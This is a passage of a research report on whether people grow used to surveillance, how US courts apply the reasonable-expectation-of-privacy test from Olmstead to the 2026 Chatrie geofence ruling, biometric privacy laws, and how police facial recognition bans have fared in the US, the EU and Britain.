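In Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, older people were more tolerant of the state monitoring people online than younger people were, and the gap was similar in all three countries. If people judged surveillance by what they grew up with, older people should have been much more tolerant than younger people in Estonia and Portugal, but about equally or less tolerant in Sweden. Trust in institutions and respect for authority predicted tolerance, but knowing about past surveillance, whether directly or through stories, films and books, did not predict it in any of the three countries.

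The findings about companies fit the theory better. In all three countries, the younger group was more willing to let companies collect and use personal information, as Schneier and Raghavan would expect of people who grew up with such collection. But the younger people who used the internet most widely and confidently may have had other reasons, such as getting more out of it. This was also a single survey of two age groups, so it can't show whether the young will become more guarded with age.

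In the interviews, several of the Estonians who had suffered most under Soviet surveillance were the most relaxed about surveillance today. Artur, whom the Soviet authorities had barred from leaving the country for seven years, scorned people who "whine" about their data. Kalmus and colleagues call this the "surveillance survival paradox" and think the reasoning is roughly that anyone who survived the KGB can cope with Google. Artur was apparently comparing modern surveillance with something much worse, which is a kind of baseline effect. But it isn't habituation, because the older Estonians had not come to accept the Soviet system and still described it as evil and dangerous.

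Some older Portuguese did not count data collection by companies as surveillance. One of them, Amélia, saw it as just a way to sell products. People who think of surveillance as informers and secret police may be calm about tracking because they don't recognise it as surveillance, and a pollster could easily mistake this for acceptance.

The interviews involved few people, and the survey included only internet users, who are not typical of Europeans in their seventies. In the United States, Cullen and Nicholas found that people whose local newspapers had published tax lists in the 1920s became more guarded about their incomes. Past surveillance can evidently make people more guarded, more relaxed or neither, so exposure alone seems unlikely to decide what they accept.

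### Wanting control and expecting none

Marketers have often argued that people give up their data because they think the discounts and free services are worth it. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper disputed this in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of 1,506 American adults who used the internet. They classed people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little control over it.

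By this measure 58% of Americans were resigned. Overall, 84% wanted control and 65% had come to accept that they had little.

The result is strong evidence that most people had not stopped caring about control, but it is a less convincing measure of resignation. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% of people would agree with both by chance (84% of 65%), so the 58% overlap doesn't show that wanting control and despairing of it are psychologically linked. Agreeing with both statements also doesn't mean that someone has stopped resisting, since a privacy campaigner who is suing Google could agree with them too.

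Turow, Hennessy and Draper also found that people who knew more about how marketers use data were more willing to hand over their data for a discount. These people may be making an informed trade, as marketers might argue, or they may think a shop can learn so much about them anyway that they might as well take the discount. It's hard to tell which without asking them why.

Draper and Turow (2019) go further in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, arguing that companies encourage this feeling because it is good for business. Companies reassure people with friendly statements about how much they value privacy, but write the details in jargon and put them where hardly anyone will look. They also call a document a "privacy policy" when much of it explains how they will use people's data. Someone who tries to find out how their data is used is likely to end up confused and decide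 it isn't worth the effort.

These tactics are common, but their effect on people's attitudes is harder to establish. Companies might write confusing policies to protect themselves from lawsuits, with users' resignation as a convenient by-product. The Montpellier study also suggests that people can become resigned without such tactics. The researchers explained everything, got signed consent and kept the data secure, and Dany still decided that resistance was pointless. People may become resigned simply because they feel they can't stop the data collection.

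The younger people Kalmus and colleagues interviewed gave different reasons for tolerating tracking by companies. Jenny, from Sweden, said "there's nothing I can do" because she needed her phone for work. Sigrid, from Estonia, wasn't much bothered by Google's tracking and thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm. Simão, from Portugal, by contrast, had left WhatsApp when Facebook bought it. Jenny was resigned and Sigrid was accepting tracking in return for its benefits, the trade that marketers describe, but Google's data on them would look much the same.

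### Whether concern changes behaviour

People often say they worry about their privacy and then share a great deal of personal information, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. Many people take it as proof that the worry isn't serious. The law professor Daniel Solove, whom Roques and colleagues cite, replies that there is no contradiction, because general worries and particular decisions are different things. For example, someone can care about privacy and still give a courier their address.

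Most studies of the paradox compare worried people with relaxed people at one moment. If the worried people share less, that could be because they are older or have different jobs. In *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2023) surveyed the same 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart, in 2014 and 2015. This let them test whether people who became more worried than their own average also shared less than their own average.

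People shared slightly less information online when they were more concerned about privacy, and more concerned people shared slightly less than others. Both correlations were about -0.10, so differences in concern account for only about 1% of the differences in how much people share. People's opinions on whether sharing was sensible predicted their behaviour far better. Those who thought it was sensible tended to share more, with a correlation of 0.66 between people. This makes most people look more consistent than the privacy paradox implies.

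Dienlin and colleagues also tested something close to habituation. If sharing information gets people used to it, those who shared more than usual should have been less worried six months later. The study found no significant effect. People who had become more worried did not share less six months later, either. Average concern and the amount of sharing barely changed during the year, with concern falling from 3.67 to 3.59 on a five-point scale.

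This is the largest survey here to question the same people repeatedly, but it could have missed a good deal of habituation. The average participant was 54 and many had probably been online for years, so most of their habituation might have happened before 2014. The survey also asked about privacy in general, and someone can stay worried about privacy overall but stop minding a particular practice. Only people willing to fill in a long series of questionnaires about themselves stayed in the study.

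*Silent Listeners*, by Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti (2013), provides a longer record of what people actually did. It tracked the Facebook profiles of 5,076 users in Carnegie Mellon University's network from 2005 to 2011. Between 2005 and 2009, as these users gained experience of the site, they showed less and less personal information to strangers in the network, which is the reverse of habituation. Then, around the end of 2009, in the same period that Zuckerberg said social norms had evolved, Facebook changed its settings and interface, and public sharing of some kinds of information rose again.

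Over the same years, the users revealed more and more to their friends. Facebook could see all of this, and so could some advertisers and outside developers, the "silent listeners" of the title. Users could change a setting to hide a birthday from strangers, and increasingly did, but no setting would hide it from Facebook while still letting their friends see it. Their growing openness with friends therefore doesn't show that they approved of the company watching. They may have given up on keeping things from Facebook, or may never have thought about it.

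### Telling acceptance from resignation

The best test is still the one suggested for the keystroke-logging software, which is to offer people an easy way out and see how many take it. The Montpellier researchers could have let the students switch off any sensor at any time, with no effect on their rent, and counted how many sensors the students switched off in the first month and in the eighth. The Californians who blocked their phone numbers in 1996 had an easy way out, but most got it before caller ID reached them, so we can't tell from their choice how exposure would have affected them. Facebook's privacy settings come closest to a real test. Many users who already had some experience of the site hid things from strangers when they could do so easily.

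It would also help to change who receives the information. Suppose Haya learned that the footage from the flat would now go to her future employers. If she had only stopped noticing the cameras, she would probably object at once. If she thought being watched was fine, she would not mind much, and if she were resigned, she might object but see no point in complaining. Surveys could separate these reactions by asking separately whether a practice is acceptable and whether there is any point in resisting it. The same people would need to answer both questions several times as the practice spread.

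The existing studies suggest that exposure reduces people's resistance more than their objections. In Montpellier, students stopped protecting themselves while some of their worries continued. In Helsinki, people felt better largely because they had found ways to avoid the cameras. Most Americans in the 2015 survey wanted control they didn't expect to get, and the German panel found no sign that sharing more made people worry less. But the two studies that watched people most closely had only twenty participants between them, all volunteers, and some of them did seem to stop minding. The evidence that people keep objecting is stronger for data collection by companies, which people can rarely see or avoid, than for visible cameras, where forgetting like Haya's may be common.

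## How do courts and legislatures turn public expectations into rules?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", which usually means that the police need a judge's warrant before they search. But they need one only if their action counts as a search. Since 1967, courts have mostly decided this by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

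A legal test based on what people expect can create a feedback loop. Suppose the police fly camera drones over back gardens for ten years before anybody challenges them in court. By then few people expect their gardens to be private, so a judge might rule that the drones don't violate any expectation of privacy. The police could then fly more of them, and expectations would fall further. *Privacy Nicks*, by Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, quotes an extreme version from 1974, in which the law professor Anthony Amsterdam imagined the government lowering everyone's expectations by announcing on television every half hour that it was watching them all.

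Whether the loop works depends on what "expectation" means. Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *1984*, keeps a secret diary and knows the police will probably find it. He doesn't predict that he will have privacy, but he can reasonably think he is entitled to it. If a court protects only the privacy people predict they will have, it follows the descriptive norm, and people who are resigned to surveillance lose their protection along with people who have stopped minding it. A court that protects the privacy people think they are entitled to follows the injunctive norm, which may hardly have changed.

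The Supreme Court has never settled whether its privacy test depends on the expectations people have or the ones they should have. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it said that if the government announced on television that it would enter homes without warrants, judges would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained in a separate opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that nobody knows which kind of expectation the test is about.

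### Wiretapping from *Olmstead* to *Katz*

Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents listened to his gang's telephone calls for months by tapping the lines outside their homes and office. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was not a search, because the agents had not trespassed on anyone's property or taken anything tangible. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that every unjustifiable government intrusion on privacy violated the Fourth Amendment, "whatever the means employed".

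Congress partly disagreed with the majority and in 1934 made it illegal to intercept and disclose a call. Three years later, the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using wiretaps as evidence. But the Justice Department interpreted the 1934 law as forbidding only disclosure outside the government, so agents kept wiretapping.

The Court reversed its position in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a Los Angeles phone booth where Charles Katz was placing illegal bets. Under *Olmstead* this was not a search, since the agents had not entered the booth. The Court ruled that it was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Katz had shut the door to keep his conversation private, and people at the time expected privacy in a closed phone booth. Justice John Harlan's separate opinion supplied the reasonable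 expectation test. In 1968 Congress required warrants for wiretaps and outlawed making or selling devices designed mainly for secret interception.

Protection was not weaker after 39 years of *Olmstead*, as it should have been if lawful surveillance steadily lowered expectations. One reason is probably that wiretapping is secret, so most callers had no cause to change what they expected. As the telephone spread, calls also became more private, which gave people more reason to expect privacy. In 1928 many households shared a line with neighbours, who could listen in, and operators connected many calls by hand. By 1967 most people had their own line and dialled for themselves.

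### A device that anyone can buy

The loop is more dangerous when the technology that spreads is itself used for surveillance. In 1992 federal agents pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon to check for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, even though the agents had stayed outside. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, sought to preserve the degree of privacy from the government that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791, a baseline that can't fall as people get used to new devices.

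But Scalia added a condition that could bring the loop back, which was that the ruling applied at least where the device was "not in general public use". This makes some sense, since people can be expected to guard against what their neighbours commonly do, for example by drawing the curtains. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, called the condition "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy grows as more people own the equipment. He also objected that the majority did not indicate how much use would count as general.

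Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, so a prosecutor could argue that *Kyllo* no longer protects anyone from them. *Kyllo* left that question open, because it treated using such technology on a home as a search "at least where" the technology is "not in general public use." When the Supreme Court returned to *Kyllo* in 2026, it relied on the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791, and on Scalia's view that every detail inside a home is protected, however trivial.

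### Phone location records

In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records about them, and in *Smith v. Maryland* it held the same for the numbers they dial. In both cases it reasoned that people had voluntarily given the information to a company and taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress later restored some protection by statute, for bank records in 1978 and for dialled numbers in 1986.

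The third-party doctrine, if applied to mobile phones, would let the police follow almost anyone without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), officers investigating robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records. The Court ruled that this was a search. It reasoned that people had reasonably expected that nobody was recording all their movements, because the police could rarely afford to follow a suspect for long. New technology had removed that cost. The Court could have concluded that the expectation had gone too, but it decided that the law should now provide the protection that high costs used to.

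In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone. Wide use of a technology strengthened the claim to privacy in this case, whereas under *Kyllo* wide use could weaken the claim. The cases differ because Carpenter used the phone himself, while agents used the thermal imager on Kyllo's home.

The newest case began when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and then to three, whom Google named. One was Okello Chatrie. His data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's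 position about every two minutes, usually to within 20 metres.

The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Location History, and that people could live without the feature because only about a third of account holders had switched it on. At the hearing, its lawyer conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of users had done so. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search, even though they had examined only two hours of Chatrie's data. Five of the six justices in the majority reasoned that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in that data. In the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan refused to let protection depend on how many people use a feature, asking whether users would otherwise lose their rights if a popular feature became less popular.

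Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, rejected the reasonable expectation test and would have treated the data as Chatrie's property. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, stressed that the records covered a short time around a public place and that Chatrie had opted in.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and over 11,000 in 2020. The practice spread for ten years before the Supreme Court ruled on it, but the Court still protected people. According to the majority, most users did not know that the police could use their data this way, so they had not had a chance to get used to it.

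However, the ruling has limits. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie himself will gain nothing, because courts generally admit evidence that the police obtained in good faith under a warrant. Google had already moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Other apps still collect location data, and in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) thinks it is unclear whether the government may simply buy this data from brokers.

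*Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court's New Katz* (2026), a post on law professor Lawrence Solum's Legal Theory Blog, gives the abstract of an article by John Wrench, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice. Wrench argues that the Supreme Court has tied its Fourth Amendment test to principles from when the Amendment was adopted, which should make the test less sensitive to what people now tolerate. But judges still apply those principles using a mix of considerations in no fixed order, so it is hard to predict how they will treat the next technology.

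### Restoring the old balance

*Katz*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* fit a theory that the law professor Orin Kerr set out in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). Kerr argued that judges tighten the rules to "restore the prior equilibrium" when a new tool gives the police much more power, and loosen them when technology helps criminals. For example, cars made it easier to carry off evidence, and judges let the police search them without a warrant.

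If Kerr is right, the feedback loop is much less worrying, because judges will correct for the technology instead of giving in to it. But the correction can be slow, and a caller in 1928 would have waited 39 years for it. Judges also have to agree on what the old balance was and whether something has upset it. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) supported the government in *Chatrie*, arguing that there was probably no search because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. If Kerr and the Supreme Court's majority can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology, his theory is better at explaining past cases than at predicting new ones.

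### Why waiting favours whoever moves first

Kerr also advised the Supreme Court not to rule on a new technology until its use and its effects on society had stabilised. The Court took a similar view in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a case about a government employer reading its staff's text messages. It warned that judges risk error if they say too much about a technology "before its role in society has become clear".

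In *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, Tokson and Waldman (2021) find that judges usually adopt a social norm as though it were permanent if it looks stable, and avoid ruling until it settles if it doesn't. Tokson and Waldman think both approaches are mistakes, because norms keep changing and the law helps to change them. For instance, early limits on where people could smoke made smoking less acceptable, which then made stricter limits possible.

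While judges wait for a privacy norm to settle, the company that sells the technology shapes that norm by choosing the default settings, encouraging people to share more and playing down the risks. Meanwhile the police can use the technology without a warrant. Because the company profits from collecting data, a ruling that follows the resulting norm will suit it. Norms can take decades to settle even partly, and by then a newer technology may have started the process again.

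Existing equipment also makes the next form of surveillance look like a small step. Once a city has traffic cameras, it can add facial recognition without installing anything new on the street. Judges have also compared new surveillance with older forms. In 2008 a federal appeals court let agents monitor a suspect's internet and email traffic, relying on an earlier ruling about a device that recorded dialled telephone numbers.

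However, judges who rule early can get it badly wrong. *Olmstead* came in 1928, when fewer than half of American homes had a telephone, and it probably did more damage than no ruling would have. Tokson and Waldman propose making rulings on new technologies easier to overturn and giving legislatures and agencies a larger part in writing the rules. That would have helped with *Olmstead*, but it would also leave the police and the public less sure of the law.

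### Privacy nicks

Hartzog and colleagues are more pessimistic than Kerr. They argue that the law focuses on large invasions of privacy and ignores "privacy nicks", uses of technology that each expose people a little more but carry little or no immediate risk. People get used to each nick, so they accept the next more easily. Diamantis makes a similar argument about companies moving in small steps, but Hartzog and colleagues put more of the blame on lawmakers and judges, who usually act only when someone can show serious harm.

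They contrast nicks with "chops", which are large and sudden. Their main example is Clearview AI, which collected about three billion photographs from the internet so that police could identify people by their faces. Most people first heard of it from a newspaper report in January 2020, and regulators and other technology companies objected at once.

Hartzog and colleagues' examples of nicks are much more ordinary. Summer camps use facial recognition to pick out children in photographs for their parents. This adds little risk at a camp, where parents already expect staff to watch their children closely, but it may make the same system seem natural at school. Apple's Face ID keeps an encrypted record of the owner's face on the phone itself, which they consider excellent design, but it gets people used to having their faces scanned every day. Amazon's Ring doorbells put cameras along whole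 streets as individual households install them.

Hartzog and colleagues want lawmakers to consider harm to groups as well as individuals, regulate how companies design their products, and ban the most dangerous practices, including facial recognition. They don't think requiring consent or warrants is enough, because surveillance can keep growing even when everyone follows those rules.

This argument is weak in its claim that small intrusions make people accept large ones. Hartzog and colleagues treat Ring's sales, which exceeded 1.4 million in 2020, as a sign that the cameras did not alarm people. But the buyers were doing the watching, and sales don't measure what passers-by thought. The studies of people living under observation suggest that exposure reduces their resistance more than their objections to being watched. Reduced resistance may be enough for surveillance to grow, but the remaining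 objections leave more public support for new limits than Hartzog and colleagues expect.

*Chatrie* also counts against their prediction that the reasonable expectation test is "doomed to fail", at least for location data. But it does not protect against most of the nicks they describe, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so Amazon and the summer camps can continue as before. To stop them, a legislature would have to restrict something nearly harmless because of what it might lead to, which is politically difficult.

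### Rules that don't depend on expectations

Some legislatures have written rules that apply however common a practice becomes. New York did this in 1903 when it required written consent to use someone's picture in advertising. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is far broader. It requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for any use of personal data. To identify people by their faces or fingerprints, an organisation generally needs their explicit consent unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

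Expectations matter a little under the GDPR. Companies can sometimes use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", and according to the regulation's preamble, whether that interest is enough depends partly on what people reasonably expect. A practice that has become familiar might therefore be easier to justify.

Rules that require consent can also allow a practice to return. Facebook stopped suggesting names for faces in Europeans' photographs in 2012, under pressure from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, it offered Europeans facial recognition again and asked for their consent. Hartzog and colleagues object to procedural rules because of outcomes like this, although in this case Facebook shut the system down worldwide in 2021. The GDPR may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing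 the definition of personal data and making it easier to train AI on such data, mainly to reduce the burden on businesses.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is narrower but has had more visible effects. A company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their fingerprints or face scans, and get a written release. If it doesn't, they can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the state's supreme court decided the case of a 14-year-old boy whose thumbprint the Six Flags theme park had taken for a season pass. It ruled that his mother could sue on his behalf without showing that the scan had done him any other harm.

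Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has changed what companies do. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim under the act over its face recognition, the same year it shut the system down. When Amazon added recognition of familiar visitors to Ring doorbells in December 2025, it did not offer the feature in Illinois. The law was still affecting companies seventeen years after it passed, even though people had been unlocking their phones with their faces for eight years.

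The Illinois legislature has weakened the penalties, though. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that a company broke the law every time it scanned an employee's finger without consent. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that the ruling could cost it $17 billion. In August 2024 legislators limited each person to one payment, however many times a company had scanned them. Companies still need consent, but employers can make signing the release a condition of the job, so many workers have little real choice. The law has never applied to state or local government agencies, so the police can use facial recognition unless another law stops them.

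## Have the bans on police facial recognition held?

Between 2019 and 2021, about two dozen US state and local governments passed laws restricting facial recognition. Several of the best-known city bans are still law, but state legislatures have dropped or loosened theirs. In Britain, which never had a ban, police have scanned millions of faces.

### Searching a photograph and scanning a crowd

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for other faces, and gives each pair a similarity score. The police choose a threshold, and the software ignores any score below it. Lowering the threshold helps them find more of the people they are looking for but also produces more false matches.

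In a stored-image search, officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and compare it with a database such as custody photographs. In live facial recognition, a camera scans everyone who walks past and alerts a nearby officer if a face resembles one on a watchlist. A live camera on a high street checks thousands of people, hardly any of whom the police suspect of anything. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, police in England and Wales ran 252,798 stored-image searches in 2024 and scanned 4.6 million faces live.

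### The bans of 2019 to 2021

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban facial recognition. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* reports that the ban covered the police and other city departments. The same law required departments to write a policy and get the city's elected supervisors to approve any surveillance technology they used or wanted to buy. Private businesses were exempt, so a shop could still scan its customers' faces. The ban also didn't apply to federal agencies, because a city law can't bind them.

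Oakland's council unanimously passed its own ban in July 2019, and Boston, Portland and Austin followed in 2020. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021. It reports no new bans in 2022 or 2023.

Studies had found that facial recognition software was less accurate on Black people, and the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020 made councils more willing to act on those findings. Minneapolis passed its own ban in February 2021, also unanimously. Vermont banned nearly all police use of the software, Virginia stopped local police from using it, and California banned it only on devices that officers carry, such as body cameras.

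### How the reversals happened

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and lifted the ban in July 2022. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2022), homicide reports in the city had risen by 67% over two years compared with the previous two. The police superintendent said officers needed the technology to solve these crimes. Ten national civil liberties groups asked the council to strengthen the ban instead.

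The new rules limited searches to cases involving violent crime or missing people. In the first nine months, police made 15 requests, all concerning Black people, and ran 13 searches. Biometric Update reports that the searches produced five possible matches, two of them wrong, and no arrests. Facial recognition can therefore have had little effect on the murder rate in those months.

Lobbying seems to be the main reason Virginia loosened its 2021 ban. The legislature had passed the ban with little input from the companies that make the software, but State Senator Scott Surovell said their lobbyists came prepared the following year. From July 2022, local police could use any system that scored at least 98% for accuracy in a federal test and performed about equally well across demographic groups. The new law barred police from using the software for real-time surveillance or treating a match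 as probable cause for a warrant. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the campaign for the ban, said companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans elsewhere.

By then, the companies could also point to federal tests showing large improvements in accuracy, including one that found little variation by skin tone or gender. But another federal agency reported that major systems still failed disproportionately often to match African Americans. Even so, the improvements weakened the case of opponents who had relied mainly on the software's mistakes.

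California's ban expired on 1 January 2023 under a time limit set by state senators. An attempt to make it permanent had failed in 2022, when shoplifting and smash-and-grab robberies were in the news. In 2023 Phil Ting, the assemblyman who had co-sponsored the ban, backed a bill to allow police use, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. The ACLU, Ting's former ally, supported a rival bill to ban the technology in body cameras until 2034.

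San Francisco never repealed its 2019 ban, but in March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which expanded police powers and removed other controls on cameras and drones. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), a critical article from a local news site, says that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, helped fund the campaign and later donated towards a $10 million police surveillance centre. The advocacy group Secure Justice is now suing the city, alleging that it has violated the ban.

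### What is left of the bans

The table covers seven cities and three states. An entry of "No repeal reported" is weaker evidence than a recent confirmation that the law is in force, because a small change to a city ordinance can go unreported.

| Place | Year of ban | What it covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | Police and other city departments | Weakened: ban remains, but voters removed related controls in 2024 |
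| Oakland | 2019 | Police and other city agencies | No repeal reported |
| California | 2019 | Body cameras and other devices officers carry | Expired in January 2023 |
| Boston | 2020 | City government, including police | No repeal reported |
| Portland | 2020 | City government, including police | No repeal reported |
| Austin | 2020 | Police | No repeal reported |
| Vermont | 2020 | Nearly all police use | Weakened: exception for child sex crimes since 2021 |
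| New Orleans | 2020 | Police | Lifted in July 2022, with limits on use |
| Minneapolis | 2021 | Police and other city agencies | No repeal reported |
| Virginia | 2021 | Local police | Replaced by rules permitting use in July 2022 |

Three of the ten bans have ended, two are weaker and five appear intact. All three state bans ended or became weaker, compared with two of the seven city bans. Perhaps state legislators had to answer to voters beyond the liberal cities where the bans were popular, and software companies had more to gain from lobbying a state than a single city.

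The table probably exaggerates how often bans fail, because its ten entries are not a random sample. Repeals attract national news coverage, while a small city that keeps its ban does not. If New Orleans were the only one of about 23 cities to have lifted its ban, 4% of the bans would have been lifted, but Biometric Update says that "some" had been repealed by 2023 and doesn't list them.

There has also been at least one new ban. Milwaukee's police department stopped using facial recognition after public opposition, according to News From The States' *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police ban it now*. The table omits this ban because a department can reverse its own policy more easily than a council can repeal a law.

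### Getting a match from somebody else

A ban on using the software doesn't necessarily stop police from using its results. The Washington Post reviewed police documents and found that officers in Austin and San Francisco had repeatedly asked police in neighbouring towns to run suspects' photographs through the software. San Francisco's police did this at least five times after the ban took effect, but never got a match.

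The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) pointed out that police can also receive a name from a shop that uses the software. Such searches are hard to detect because police often don't mention them. In Jacksonville, Florida, officers used facial recognition to identify a man who had sold $50 worth of cocaine, but left the search out of the police report. The five known requests in San Francisco are therefore a minimum.

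New Orleans police went further and relied on live facial recognition run by a private group, Project NOLA. The ACLU objected that this let police get around the council's law, and that a private operator could escape the open-records and privacy laws that apply to a public agency. After the arrangement became public, the council considered but did not pass a law endorsing it.

Even the places that reversed their bans did not openly approve live scanning. Virginia's legislature prohibited it while legalising other uses, and New Orleans's council wouldn't endorse it even after the police had benefited from it. The ACLU says police and other officials across the country recognise that the public doesn't accept live scanning on the streets. This is an advocacy group's account of private conversations, but both decisions are consistent with it.

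### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union drew the legal line in nearly the same place. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), by the British civil liberties group Liberty, sets out the exceptions. Police may use it when strictly necessary to find missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a serious crime. That crime must be on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

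Each use needs prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency police can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours and stop if they are refused. A French officer might get permission to look for a kidnapped child, but not to spot shoplifters. The Act doesn't impose the same ban on searching stored images, but it does prohibit building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras. This report classes the Act as a settlement that includes a prohibition.

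### Britain's expansion

British police began public trials of live facial recognition in 2016 without any law written for it. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached privacy, data protection and equality law, in a case that Liberty brought for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man. Police revised their guidance and kept using the technology. Four local councils, including Islington and Newham in London, passed motions calling for a ban, but Big Brother Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against the technology, describes the motions as symbolic.

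By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had announced 40 more camera vans that January to extend it to every force, and London's Metropolitan Police had installed fixed cameras in Croydon. In April, the High Court gave judgment in a second major challenge to police use of the technology. The judges had to decide whether the Metropolitan Police's policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). The judgment evidently did not halt the expansion, since the force announced more fixed cameras for the West End and Soho in June.

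Parliament was slow to get involved. MPs first debated live facial recognition in detail in November 2024, according to PoliticsHome. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. The law will arrive at least ten years after the first trials, with the vans and cameras already in place. Tokson and Waldman warn that this order of events favours whoever moves first.

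### The cases for and against

A camera can check for 16,000 wanted people at once, more faces than an officer could memorise. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts. All but ten identified the right person, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. The system automatically deletes the image of anyone who doesn't match. Police can also use it to find missing or vulnerable people. Supporters could reasonably say that a momentary scan is less intrusive than an officer stopping someone to ask their name.

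The ten mistakes amounted to 0.0003% of the faces scanned and about one in 200 alerts. The second figure matters more to someone an officer has just stopped. Eight of the ten people were Black, a far higher share than in London's population, although police may have put the cameras in areas where more Black people live. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory had found no difference between groups, but Liberty cites an expert who thinks the tests can't support the claim that the system is unbiased.

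The evidence of bias is clearer for searches of stored images. At certain settings, the tool that British police used gave false matches for 9.9% of Black women and 0.1% of white women. Liberty's journalists found that some forces had lobbied to keep the biased settings because more accurate ones produced fewer matches.

The main civil liberties objection would remain even if the software were more accurate. In Britain, people don't normally have to identify themselves to police who have no reason to suspect them, but live facial recognition checks everyone to find suspects. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists held between 14,919 and 16,883 people at every deployment in 2025 and hardly varied from one part of London to another, which suggests that officers were seldom looking for particular people they expected to find in the area. Hundreds of children, some as young as 12, have been on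 police watchlists. Liberty also worries that the cameras will keep people away from protests, and cites a 2019 study in which 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would avoid events that used them.

Liberty would accept a ban on live facial recognition with roughly the EU's exceptions, while Big Brother Watch wants to ban it outright and regards the EU's rules as the minimum.

Much depends on how many of the people arrested would have escaped otherwise, and there is little evidence on that. In April 2026 the policing minister told Parliament that the Home Office had not formally assessed the cameras' effect on local crime or compared them with traditional methods (Jones, *Police*, 2026). The number of scans per arrest also varies widely. The Metropolitan Police's figures imply about 3,500 scans per arrest. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*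 (2026) cites 2.2 million scans and 117 arrests in Essex over two years, or about 19,000 scans per arrest. It also reports only 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in early 2026, such a steep fall in the arrest rate that the two London figures may count arrests differently.

### What people support, and what they think the law says

Most British people support police use of facial recognition when asked about it in general. The Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025 for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* and found 64% in favour and 11% against. But only 14% were strongly in favour, and the answers changed a great deal with the details.

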